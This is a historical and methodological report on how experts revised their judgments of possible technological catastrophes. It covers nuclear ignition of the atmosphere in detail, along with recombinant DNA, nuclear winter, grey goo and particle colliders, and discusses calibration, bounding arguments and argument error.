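# How expert judgments of technological catastrophe were revised over time

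## What it means to revise a judgment of catastrophe

Since 1942, scientists have asked several times whether a new technology could destroy or cripple civilization. Physicists asked this about the atomic bomb before anyone had built one, and biologists asked it about genetic engineering soon after the first experiments. The question came up later about the smoke from a nuclear war, self-replicating machines and particle colliders. In each case experts gave a first answer, and over the following years the answer or the grounds for it changed. This report calls either kind of change a revision.

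Most of these people had no common method. According to Beard and Bronson's *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (2023), an academic discipline devoted to such dangers formed only gradually, around the time of the astronomer Martin Rees's book *Our Final Century* (2003). By then experts had already given their first answers to all five questions.

| Question | Raised | Feared mechanism | First expert judgment | Present judgment |
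|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could a nuclear bomb ignite the atmosphere? | 1942 | Nuclear fusion spreads from the fireball through the nitrogen of the air | Grave enough to consider giving up the bomb | Excluded: the hot air loses energy faster than the reactions supply it |
| Could recombinant DNA (genes spliced together from different species) cause epidemics? | 1971–73 | Gut bacteria with foreign genes escape and spread toxins, drug resistance or cancer | Serious concern; a halt to two types of experiment | Minimal danger from the laboratory work |
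| Would a nuclear war bring on a "nuclear winter"? | 1982–83 | Soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and harvests fail | After a large war, the end of civilization and perhaps extinction | Open: severe cooling if enough soot rises high enough, which is in dispute |
| Could "grey goo" consume the biosphere? | 1986 | Tiny machines copy themselves without limit, using living things as raw material | A real danger, to prevent by careful design | No such machine exists, and manufacturing has no need of one |
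| Could a particle collider destroy the Earth? | 1983, and again in 1999 | A collision creates an object or a new state of space that consumes the planet | "Not plausible", then "firmly excluded" | No significant risk |

The initial judgments in the rows differ widely. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the American bomb project, thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ignition. The collider physicists were calm from the beginning. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) recounts that when the public began to worry about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, the theorist Frank Wilczek called a disaster "not plausible". A panel on which he sat then reported it "firmly excluded". The physicists have since revised their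 argument considerably but hardly changed their verdict. The grey goo row follows the writings of the engineer K. Eric Drexler, who described the danger in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and argued in 2004, with Chris Phoenix, that useful molecular manufacturing does not require free-living replicators.

### The terms

A *credence* is the probability, from 0 to 1, that a person gives to a claim. A climate scientist who thinks a nuclear war would be as likely as not to cause worldwide crop failure has a credence of 0.5 that it would. *Calibration* is agreement between the probabilities a person states and how often the events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, it rains on about one in ten of the days to which she gave a 10% chance of rain. Nobody can check a forecast of the end of the world this way, because there is no series of similar cases to count.

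A *conditional estimate* is the probability of a catastrophe given that something else happens first. Someone who gives a credence of 0.8 to famine after a war between the United States and Russia has not yet estimated how likely the war is. An estimate can also depend on several conditions. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) reports that researchers largely agree the Earth would cool if large volumes of soot reached the stratosphere, but disagree about whether the soot would get there.

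The *mechanism* is the chain of physical, biological or social steps that would lead to the catastrophe. One feared product of particle colliders is the strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that might turn ordinary atomic nuclei into more of itself. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) lists five requirements that must all be met for a strangelet to consume the Earth: stable strange matter exists, some small pieces of it carry negative charge, the collider can make them, a piece survives the collisions that slow it down, and it keeps fusing with nuclei in a runaway reaction.

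A *bounding argument* shows that a risk lies below some limit by assuming the worst wherever knowledge is missing. Cosmic rays have struck the Moon for 4.5 billion years without turning it into strange matter. The RHIC panel used this *natural experiment*, an event outside the laboratory that tests a prediction, to derive upper limits on the risk of running the collider for ten years. The limits ranged from one in 100,000 down to two in 100 billion, depending on how pessimistic the assumptions were. Kent insists that these are bounds, not estimates. The true risk could lie anywhere below them, including at zero, and a loose bound may reflect only how little can be inferred from the Moon's survival.

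### Four things that can change

When experts revise a judgment of catastrophe, they may change their estimate of its probability or severity, their account of its mechanism, or their confidence in the analysis, and these need not change together.

Physicists quickly dismissed the idea that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, so credence in that mechanism fell to almost nothing. Credence that nuclear weapons could end humanity rose, however, as new mechanisms were proposed. In 1955 the Russell-Einstein Manifesto warned that radioactive fallout from a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, and by the early 1980s Carl Sagan and his colleagues had added soot as another possible cause. A historian who followed only the ignition problem would conclude that the danger had been dismissed and would miss these later mechanisms.

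Revised estimates of severity are similarly hard to interpret. Ross writes that large follow-up studies in the 1980s softened the most extreme predictions of nuclear winter but upheld the general finding of catastrophic cooling. When atmospheric scientists returned to the subject in 2007, they modelled a much smaller war, between India and Pakistan, and found that it would also cause harmful cooling, though not a nuclear winter. The worst case had become somewhat milder, but more kinds of war now seemed able to do global harm, so it isn't obvious whether the total risk rose or fell.

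Changes of confidence are the hardest to see, because a stated probability normally leaves them out. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk report gives the probability of catastrophe only on condition that its own argument is sound. Let $p$ be the probability in the report, $f$ the chance that its argument is flawed, and $r$ the chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall risk is then

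$$(1-f)\,p + f\,r$$

and the report supplies only $p$. Suppose that figure is one in a billion. A reader who sees one chance in a thousand that the argument contains a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it does, gets one in a million from the second term alone. That is a thousand times the figure in the report. The possibility that the reasoning behind an estimate is itself flawed is called *argument error*. The two thousandths are guesses, and Ord and colleagues admit that accurate values are almost impossible to come by. Still, one conclusion survives any reasonable choice: once a stated risk is far smaller than the chance of a mistake, shrinking it further should barely move the reader.

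The estimated risk of disaster at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) fell in the same revision that exposed a flaw in its safety case. An analysis central to that case had put the chance of disaster below two in a billion for each year of operation. In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the cosmic-ray argument ignored a selection effect, since only people on surviving planets can look back on a record of survival. They corrected the argument and arrived at a limit below one in a trillion, lower by a factor of 2,000. Their correction also showed that the collider had been running for five years on a flawed safety report.

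### Three ways a question closes

The endings differ in what would make people start worrying again, though they can look alike because people stop worrying in all of them.

Physicists settled the question of atmospheric ignition by ruling out the mechanism. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, told Kent through an intermediary in 2000 that the analysis was definitive because there was no plausible way to reach the conditions necessary for a runaway reaction. A question settled this way can be reopened only if someone finds an error in the physics.

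Experience settled the question of how dangerous recombinant DNA was, though nobody proved that a hybrid bacterium could never cause an epidemic. Laboratories kept making hybrid bacteria under guidelines that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in July 1976, and within a few years the researchers' experience showed the dangers to be minimal, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. This is good evidence about the experiments people did, with the precautions they took. For some of that work, the guidelines required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory, and a safe record with those bacteria is weaker evidence about robust ones.

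Interest in a predicted catastrophe can also lapse before anyone tests the prediction. After the Soviet Union collapsed and treaties cut the arsenals, many scientists and policymakers turned away from nuclear winter for nearly two decades, by Ross's account. They had a reason to, since a large war had become less likely, but that had no bearing on whether such a war would cause a nuclear winter. Nobody had settled how much soot burning cities would send into the stratosphere, and the question was still open when interest revived. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) found that uncertainty accumulates at every step from the detonation to the harvest. It included no new modeling and attached no outcome to any of its four war scenarios. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own study in 2027. Grey goo also faded from discussion untested, because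 there was no replicator to test.

### Dating a change of mind without numbers

Few of the early judgments were numerical, and the biologists explained why most plainly. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) wrote in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", since there were few experimental data. Without past cases, a probability can't be estimated from how often something has happened, and an untested mechanism provides little basis for calculating one. The physicists did make calculations, but even they mostly gave no probability. Kent finds nothing in the 1946 report on ignition from which anyone could derive one. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists had by then published no probability of a black-hole disaster at CERN's Large Hadron Collider.

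Figures for the probability of catastrophe often come from spoken remarks. Compton reportedly told an interviewer that the bomb project had set a limit of three chances in a million, and Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the main study of black holes at CERN, spoke of probabilities below $10^{-40}$ in a talk at Oxford. Both figures are decent evidence of how sure the speaker was.

Numerical estimates can also mislead. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, give the example of an estimate that put the yearly chance of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia between 0.001% and 7%. Policymakers and journalists tend to reduce such a range to its midpoint or one of its ends. Or they ignore it because they take its width as a sign that nobody knows anything, even though an upper bound of 7% a year ought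 to alarm them.

Historians can trace how scientists revised their judgment of a danger even without numerical estimates, because such changes tend to leave dated records. The letter from Berg and colleagues, published on 26 July 1974, asked researchers everywhere to postpone two types of experiment. In February 1975, a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed that research should go ahead under strict rules. The NIH guidelines that followed can be used as a crude scale of risk. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* records that the Asilomar participants had adopted the principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The level the guidelines assigned to an experiment, from P1 (ordinary good practice) to P4 (airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving), therefore shows how dangerous the drafters thought it was. When a committee later lowers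 that level, the date of its decision shows when the judgment was revised.

Successive drafts are useful too. In the first version of their paper, the RHIC panel wrote that some of their bounds left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent objected that one of those bounds allowed a chance of about one in 10,000 that the Earth would be destroyed. In the second version, the panel withdrew the phrase, declined to say what limit would be acceptable, and based their unchanged conclusion on theory.

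These traces need careful interpretation. A moratorium shows what people were prepared to do, which depends on the stakes as well as on how likely they thought the harm was. A biologist who put the chance of an epidemic at one in a thousand could still have signed the 1974 letter. Dates also change as historians open more archives. Many accounts begin the recombinant DNA story at a conference in June 1973, but *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes Berg and about eighty others discussing the hazards at a summer school in Sicily in 1971.

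### Where the estimates come from

More recent researchers have tried harder to produce numbers. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviews 66 sources that do so. Some researchers extrapolate from a historical record, such as that of volcanic eruptions, so they must choose a *reference class*, the set of past cases they will treat as comparable. Others split a catastrophe into steps and multiply the conditional probabilities, or adapt a large scientific model built for another purpose. The rest ask people for estimates. They may consult one expert, average survey answers, or use structured rounds, such as the well-known Delphi technique, in which experts see one another's reasons and can then revise their estimates.

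Beard and colleagues scored each method on rigour, handling of uncertainty, ease of use and usefulness, and every method scored low on at least one. The better methods were harder to carry out. Easy methods dominate, and 45% of the sources relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. These included every source on artificial intelligence. A few hours of training can make most people reasonably good at judging their own uncertainty, but few of those who gave personal estimates mentioned any. Even "superforecasters", people selected for their record of predicting world events, do markedly worse on questions more than a year ahead.

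Calculating a risk does not make up for weak inputs. Two groups of researchers used the same simple model to estimate the chance that laboratory work on altered influenza viruses would start a pandemic. Both multiplied the probability of a laboratory infection by the probability that it would spread outside, but their estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million.

Beard and colleagues cite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as an example of better practice, because it uses one set of terms for how likely something is and another for how much confidence it has in the finding. This separates two of the things that can change when a judgment is revised. Many who write about existential risk don't make this distinction. Beard and colleagues think this is mainly to protect their reputations, since an expert who admits to uncertainty looks less credible and one who sets out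 the reasoning in full gives critics something to attack.

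## Igniting the atmosphere with a nuclear bomb

The first of the five questions arose in the summer of 1942, when the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer brought a few colleagues to Berkeley, California, to plan the atomic bomb. *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, 1961) lists nine people at the meeting, including Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski. An atomic bomb gets its energy from *fission*, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as those of uranium. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (Chadwick, Hale and colleagues, 2023) repeats the traditional account that the group finished discussing fission quickly and spent the rest of its time on a weapon Teller had been considering, which would get its energy from *fusion*, the joining of light nuclei. Fusion needs enormous heat, and Teller thought a fission bomb could supply it to a vessel of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen.

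The fear about the atmosphere grew out of the plan to ignite deuterium with a fission bomb. Teller asked whether such a bomb could also ignite the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei release a lot of energy when they fuse. The heat from the first reactions might start others, and the burning might spread around the world.

### From Berkeley to Trinity

Bethe, an authority on the fusion that powers the Sun, checked the idea at once. In a 1991 interview, printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he called it "such absolute nonsense". He had worked out whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react, and found it "just incredibly unlikely". Nuclei repel one another because they carry positive charge. A nitrogen nucleus has seven protons and a deuterium nucleus has one, so at a given distance two nitrogen nuclei repel each other 49 times as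 strongly as two deuterium nuclei. According to Philip Ball's *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, in Nautilus, Bethe told another interviewer in 1982 that he "didn't believe it from the first minute" and that Teller's calculation contained unjustified assumptions.

Oppenheimer took it much harder. He went by train to see Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago part of the project, at Compton's holiday house on a lake in Michigan. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) follows Compton's memoir in reporting that the two men concluded further experiments were needed to confirm that the air was safe. (Ball dates the visit to July 1943, a year too late.) In an interview for Web of Stories, Teller recalled that Compton treated the danger as a main argument for giving the bomb work its own site. Hawkins gives more ordinary reasons for founding Los Alamos,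 such as secrecy and the need to bring scattered groups together.

By Bethe's account, Teller was soon convinced that the air would not ignite, and so was Oppenheimer when he got back from Michigan. Compton went on worrying for years. Bethe's explanation was that Compton never saw Bethe's calculation or the much better ones that Konopinski made later. If that is right, their confidence differed less because of the physics than because Compton had not read the calculations.

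Hitler heard a cruder version of the fear in the same year. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, had asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a fission reaction might continue without limit, and got no final answer. Speer wrote that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the possibility that the earth might become a glowing star under his rule. Ball doubts that this held the German project back, since its scientists didn't expect to finish a bomb in time to affect the war.

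At Los Alamos, Teller gave the nitrogen problem to Konopinski, and the two apparently wrote an unpublished report on it in 1943. By the morning of the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, the subject had become a joke, and Enrico Fermi offered bets on whether the bomb would set fire to the atmosphere. But James Conant, a senior administrator of the project, had expected a quick flash, and when the light lasted for seconds he first thought that the air really had caught fire. Bethe told Horgan that this never occurred to him. He worried that the initiator, which he had helped design, would fail and the bomb would fizzle.

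### Bethe's public argument

The question arose again within months, because the US Navy was planning to test atomic bombs at sea and to explode one under water. Percy Bridgman, an expert on high-pressure physics, wrote to Bethe that the explosion might start fusion in the water. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he thought that no human mind had "imagination enough to envisage what might happen" in such new territory, and that to an outsider the case for running even a slight risk of such a colossal catastrophe looked weak. He didn't really expect the world to end. He worried more that the public would later learn how flimsy the evidence for safety had been and turn against science altogether. His warning reached General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, in March 1946, but had no clear effect on the tests.

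In the same month, Bethe (1946) answered such worries in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He first argued that the air or water around a bomb reaches only about a million degrees, because the bomb contains far more inert material than explosive and all of it absorbs energy. The centre of an ordinary star is at about 20 million degrees. Even in the star, the main reactions would need several million years to use up the carbon, which is at least $10^{14}$ times too slow for an explosion.

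Readers had asked Bethe why stars can burn if water cannot. He answered that heat can hardly escape from a star. A bomb would heat only a small volume of water, and radiation would carry the energy into the surrounding cold water almost immediately. To sustain itself, fusion would have to release energy faster than radiation removed it, and Bethe found that at 20 million degrees the most probable reactions fell short by a factor of at least $10^{26}$. The alternative was to heat a huge volume at once, which would require a bomb many powers of ten larger than anyone had contemplated.

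Some scientists objected that this stretched existing knowledge too far. Bethe replied that the particles move with less energy than those physicists routinely studied in the laboratory. He extrapolated down to these energies using George Gamow's theory of how nuclei tunnel through their mutual repulsion, which had passed every test on light nuclei at low energies. He thought the greatest danger was an unknown *resonance*, a particular energy at which two nuclei react far more readily than usual. Even when he assumed the strongest possible resonance, his result was many powers of ten short of a chain reaction.

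Bethe also drew on evidence from stars, which contain the elements that are abundant in air and water. If these elements reacted readily below 20 million degrees, the stars would have consumed them. He treated this only as supporting evidence, because astronomers' estimates of the temperatures inside stars also came from theory. His assurance applied to the bombs of 1946. He thought future bombs would be safe too, but he called a detailed study "absolutely essential" before anyone tested an improved design.

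### The calculation in LA-602

Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin completed LA-602, a study of whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere, on 14 August 1946, thirteen months after the Trinity test. Bridgman's letter may have prompted it, though that is only a guess from the dates. Popular accounts often put the study before the test. Hot Air's *The fear that a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere* (2019), for instance, dates Teller and Konopinski's work to six months before Trinity.

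The three physicists asked whether air has an ignition temperature, at which fusion would supply energy faster than the hot air loses it. Wherever they lacked data they chose the more dangerous assumption, so LA-602 is a bounding argument. The reaction they feared most joins two nitrogen nuclei into magnesium and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus):

$$^{14}\mathrm{N}+{}^{14}\mathrm{N}\;\rightarrow\;{}^{24}\mathrm{Mg}+\alpha+17.7\ \mathrm{MeV}$$

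An MeV is a million electronvolts, a convenient unit of energy for single nuclei. Nitrogen nuclei can also react in ways that release less, but the three counted the full 17.7 MeV every time. The average gain for each nitrogen nucleus, per second, is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,N\,\langle\sigma v\rangle\times 17.7\ \mathrm{MeV}$$

where $N$ is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air, about $4\times10^{19}$, and $v$ is the speed at which two of them approach each other. The half is there because each reaction uses up two nuclei. The remaining quantity, $\sigma$, is the *cross section*, the target area that one nucleus in effect presents to another, and the angle brackets mean an average over all the speeds present in a hot gas.

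Nobody had measured the fusion cross section for two nitrogen nuclei, so Konopinski and his colleagues assumed that every contact led to fusion and used the nuclei's geometrical cross section, about 2 barns (a barn is $10^{-24}$ square centimetres). They did the calculation in two ways. The first ignored the repulsion between the nuclei and kept the cross section at 2 barns however slowly they moved. In the second, the cross section reached 2 barns only above the energy needed to overcome the repulsion, roughly 8.6 MeV, and dropped steeply below that, as Gamow's theory predicts.

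The heated air loses energy through its electrons. Particles produced by fusion share their energy mostly with other nuclei, which have similar masses, and some of it then passes to the much lighter electrons. When a fast electron swerves past a nucleus, it emits X-rays called *bremsstrahlung* (German for "braking radiation"). Air is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy escapes. Hotter electrons radiate faster, and the three physicists found the electron temperature by requiring that the electrons radiate energy as fast as the nuclei supply it.

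The loss exceeded the gain at every temperature, even with the constant cross section. But the ratio of loss to gain, which they called the safety factor, shrinks as the air gets hotter, and it is only about 1.6 near 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees. They called this the "only disquieting feature" of the analysis and wanted better measurements of the cross section.

No bomb then planned could have heated enough air to the required temperature. A fast alpha particle travels about 57 metres through air before losing its energy, so a fireball with a smaller radius would lose the particles needed to keep it hot. Heating a sphere of that radius to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of about 1.5 million kilograms of material if all the energy went into the air, but at most about 1% would. The Trinity bomb fell short by a factor of about 100 million. If nitrogen turned into oxygen and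 carbon instead, the products would travel less far and a radius of 7 metres would be enough, but that reaction yields less energy, so the safety factor would be larger.

A hydrogen bomb was more worrying than a fission bomb, since less of its energy would escape as radiation. Here the physicists relied on a further limit to the reaction, *Compton scattering*, named after Arthur Compton, in which light collides with electrons. Very hot electrons give energy to the light, and that energy is also lost to the fusion reaction. Most X-rays escape a small fireball before this can happen, but in a large one they collide on the way out, so the bigger the fireball, the faster its electrons cool. Igniting the air would require a fireball large enough to hold its alpha particles, but Compton losses would put out the burning by the time it had spread a few hundred metres.

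In the abstract of LA-602, Konopinski and his colleagues wrote that even with more powerful bombs, Compton scattering "will make a chain reaction in air impossible". Inside Science reproduces this sentence, but Wiescher and Langanke end their quotation just before it and present the abstract as leaving a potential danger from such bombs.

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" is less certain at the end. It allows that some "less simple mode of burning" might conceivably maintain itself, and that even a reaction that died out after a few hundred metres might do worldwide harm through shock and radioactive contamination. It calls further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and its experimental basis unsatisfactory. The sentence Ball quotes from Hawkins's official history includes none of these doubts and states that "science and common sense" had ruled ignition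 out.

### Three in a million

The best-known number in the story, three in a million, comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. Buck described a conversation with Compton about Oppenheimer's visit. She wrote that Compton would not have gone on with the project if the chance of vaporizing the Earth had proved to be "more than approximately three in one million", and then added, "Calculation proved the figures slightly less". Three in a million was therefore Compton's threshold for stopping, and Buck gave no separate figure for the risk itself. Some people have since proposed the same threshold for AI.

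The figure Buck printed changed as others repeated it. In 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics in Illinois, cited it as the probability the scientists had calculated. According to Horgan's article, Compton approved the test at odds slightly below "one in three million", which is one-ninth of Buck's figure.

Buck's article is weak evidence. Ball noticed that many of Compton's lines in it repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word, and wondered how much of the interview took place. Bethe thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. In 1976 he denied that there had ever been such a probability: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." LA-602 supports him to the extent that it contains no probability, as Kent also observed.

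Teller, however, did give a probability. In his interview for Web of Stories he said that measurements and calculations after the war had raised "our assurance of one in a million" to where it belonged, "none at all, call it one in many trillions". He was speaking long afterwards and may have picked up the phrase from the Buck story. But he and Bethe may not have disagreed. The calculation gives no chance of ignition, because energy losses exceed energy production at every temperature, and a safety factor of 1.6 does not mean that the air would catch fire in some fraction of trials. A probability applies only to whether the calculation is wrong. Bethe was talking about the physics, while Teller seems to have been talking about how far he had trusted it in 1945. One in a million is a remarkably small chance of error, and neither Teller nor Buck explained how anyone arrived at it.

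### Thirty years of checking

The first good evidence that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere came from attempts to start fusion deliberately. Teller's original hydrogen bomb design, later known as the Classical Super, was meant to burn deuterium, which ignites far more easily than nitrogen. *Hans Bethe and the Global Energy Problems*, a memoir by a physicist from the Soviet hydrogen-bomb programme, describes a meeting at Los Alamos in April 1946 at which Teller presented his calculations. Bethe remarked that Teller had left out the energy that hot electrons lose to X-rays, and that with this loss included the bomb would not explode. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The spark of the Super* (2026), further calculations also predicted failure, and the work stalled until Stanislaw Ulam proposed in February 1951 to compress the fuel in a separate stage. If weapon designers could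 not get deuterium to burn, a bomb was unlikely to ignite ordinary air by accident.

In 1951, before the first test of a hydrogen bomb, Teller asked the physicist Gregory Breit to redo the analysis of atmospheric ignition from first principles. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in a comment printed in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023), reports that Breit's group found better ways to treat the problem but reached essentially the same conclusion. Wellerstein doubts that Teller expected any danger.

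The measurement that LA-602 lacked came from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, where physicists in the early 1950s used a new accelerator to collide nitrogen with nitrogen and oxygen with oxygen. Wiescher and Langanke report that nitrogen fused less readily than its geometrical size suggested. Alexander Zucker, one of the experimenters, later said that for security reasons nobody had told him directly why the data were wanted. This makes the result more convincing, because he could hardly have leaned towards a reassuring answer to a question he didn't know about. Teller, by contrast, had raised the alarm, co-written the dismissal and commissioned the review.

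In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb in history, of at least 50 megatons (the energy of 50 million tons of TNT), and the air did not ignite. By itself this shows only that 50 megatons is not enough. Wiescher said in Advanced Science News' *Could a nuclear explosion set Earth's atmosphere on fire?* that the limits were "luckily never tested", but that the atmosphere is generally too thin to burn.

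Dudley reopened the question in November 1975 with "The Ultimate Catastrophe", an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in which he imagined one explosion setting off the nitrogen in the air and the hydrogen in the sea. Bethe replied in the *Bulletin*, Dudley responded with new possibilities, and the editor then closed the exchange.

The government took the article seriously enough to ask the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, which designed nuclear weapons, to assess it. The laboratory's director replied with *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975), which was scathing about Dudley and reported new calculations. His team simulated a 375-megaton explosion that released its energy in a fraction of a microsecond. They assumed nitrogen was five times as reactive as its geometrical size implies, and raised the cross sections of all the other reactions to between ten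 and a thousand times the measured values. The reaction in the air still died out after adding less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy.

The ocean calculation assumed a 500-megaton source and water with more than 100 times the real share of deuterium. Fusion added 0.006% to the energy. Because each reaction needs two deuterium nuclei, the fusion yield falls roughly with the square of their concentration, and Batzel estimated that it would be about 20,000 times lower in real seawater. Even a sea of pure heavy water, in which all the hydrogen is deuterium, did not sustain fusion.

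Batzel showed without a simulation that air does not contain enough fuel to keep itself hot enough to go on burning. Even if all the nitrogen in a volume of air burned, the air would settle at a temperature below 0.0015 MeV, with over 99% of the energy in radiation, but nitrogen nuclei must collide at about 8.6 MeV to overcome their repulsion.

LA-602 was declassified before 1979, the date Wiescher and Langanke give. Batzel's reference list of December 1975 records it as declassified on 2 February 1973, together with Breit's report. Dudley's readers, unlike Buck's in 1959, could therefore in principle have looked up the calculation.

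Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, two Livermore physicists, published the fullest treatment in 1979. They worked out the conditions under which a nuclear detonation could spread through any atmosphere or ocean, and concluded that this could not happen on Earth "under any circumstances". For a detonation to spread, an ocean would need twenty times as much deuterium as ours, or one atom for every 300 of hydrogen instead of one for every 6,000. Starting it would take an explosion of 20 million megatons, about 400,000 times the size of the largest Soviet test. (Wellerstein's comment gives 200 million megatons, apparently by mistake.) An explosion that large would heat an enormous volume all at once, which was Bethe's second route. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs released about six times as much energy, so a planet can receive that much, but Earth's oceans don't contain enough deuterium for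 a detonation to spread.

### How good the reasons were in 1945

Everything since Trinity has confirmed the physicists' judgment, but that doesn't show that they had good enough grounds for it in July 1945. The same people were repeatedly and badly wrong about fusion then. After the Berkeley meeting, they reported that for a hydrogen bomb there was "one method that can be guaranteed to work", but building one took them ten years and a different design. This mistake posed no danger to the atmosphere because they had overestimated how easily materials undergo fusion.

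Another of their mistakes went the opposite way. At Berkeley Konopinski had suggested adding tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen, to the deuterium. When a team at Purdue University measured the reaction in 1943, the cross section was so large that Bethe, in the words of one of the experimenters, "simply did not believe our results". More accurate measurements at Los Alamos in 1945 and 1946 showed that at the energies relevant to a bomb it was a hundred times that of deuterium alone. The cause was a resonance that, in the judgment of Chadwick and colleagues, nobody could have predicted before the measurements. The cross section peaks at 5 barns, more than twice the figure that LA-602 assumed for the much larger nitrogen nuclei. In 1945 nobody had made the corresponding measurement for nitrogen. (Nor was this the last such surprise: in 1954 the Castle Bravo bomb exploded with far more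 force than its designers had predicted.)

A hundredfold error would have mattered greatly to the claim that air cannot burn at *any* temperature, because the safety factor there fell to 1.6, but it would not have mattered to Trinity. That bomb was too weak to ignite the air by a factor of about 100 million, and the temperatures around it were so low that Bethe could allow for the strongest possible resonance and still have an enormous margin. He did not publish this argument until 1946, but it relied on prewar theory.

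In October 1945, Teller assured Fermi that there was "not the remotest possibility" of a hydrogen bomb igniting the atmosphere. He added that the risks had been greater at Trinity because the conclusions then had rested "on longer extrapolations from known facts". He was promoting the hydrogen bomb at the time, and it suited him to exaggerate the old uncertainty so that the new weapon looked safe by comparison. But he had the physics nearly backwards. The missing nitrogen measurement mattered for the hydrogen bomb, not for Trinity, where ignition was easy to rule out.

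Bethe's later certainty should also be treated with slight caution. Wellerstein suspects that by 1991 Bethe was sick of the subject and played down how much work and lingering concern there had been in 1945. Even so, Bethe and Konopinski had good reason to be confident about the bomb they were about to explode, though few others could check their reasoning. Compton had told Oppenheimer that they needed experiments, but he didn't get them and, if Bethe is right, never saw the calculations. The physicists of 1945 also had a strong argument for the wider claim that no bomb of any size could ignite the air, but it depended on a number that hadn't been measured. When Oak Ridge measured it, the result showed that they were right.

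## Recombinant DNA

Bethe used a calculation to dismiss the fear that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Thirty years later, the biologists who learned to splice genes could not calculate what a new bacterium might do in the human gut, and few of them had ever worked on gut bacteria.

Besides its main chromosome, a bacterium often carries small loops of DNA called *plasmids*. To make recombinant DNA, biologists remove these loops and open them with a *restriction enzyme*, a protein that cuts DNA at a particular short sequence. They cut DNA from another species with the same enzyme and mix the two, and some of the loops close again with a foreign piece inside. A bacterium that takes up such a loop copies it every time it divides, so a flask soon holds billions of copies of the foreign gene. Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant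 DNA Research* (1983), stresses how little this changes the bacterium. The foreign piece is usually one gene or less, and the bacterium already has thousands.

The worry arose because the bacterium was nearly always *Escherichia coli*. Some strains of *E. coli* live in the human intestine and exchange genes with other bacteria there, including some that cause disease. One group of biologists listed three ways an animal gene in such a bacterium could do harm: it might make a poison, it might make the bacterium more virulent or let it live somewhere new, or the DNA might enter the cells of a plant or animal and change them. In the most frightening scenario, a gut bacterium carried the genes of a tumour virus and spread cancer from person to person.

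### The experiment that Berg postponed

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, wanted to use the monkey virus SV40 to carry bacterial genes into animal cells. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters and makes human cells in a dish look like tumour cells. Polio vaccine grown in infected monkey kidney cells had already exposed many people to the virus.

In June 1971 Berg's student Janet Mertz described the plan at a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York State, and a microbiologist there, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that Pollack advised Berg to use a virus that doesn't grow "in a bug that grows in your gut". Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Accounts differ on whether Berg had planned to put the hybrid DNA into *E. coli*. Fredrickson writes that he had and that he gave up that step, while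 the National Library of Medicine says he never intended to. Either way, Berg could not tell his staff with certainty that they were safe, and he postponed the work that autumn.

The first organized review of the evidence reduced concern. In January 1973, two years before the famous Asilomar conference, Berg brought about 100 scientists to Asilomar to discuss the viruses that laboratories already handled. They found no case of these viruses causing cancer in humans, and no unusual cancer rates among the several million people who had received contaminated polio vaccine. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the NIH, had been worried enough to withhold samples of his hybrid viruses from James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, until the recipients agreed to precautions. Lewis said he left the meeting less concerned about laboratory viruses causing cancer. But the vaccine had contained ordinary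 SV40, and its record was little evidence of what the same genes would do inside a bacterium. The published proceedings do not mention recombinant DNA.

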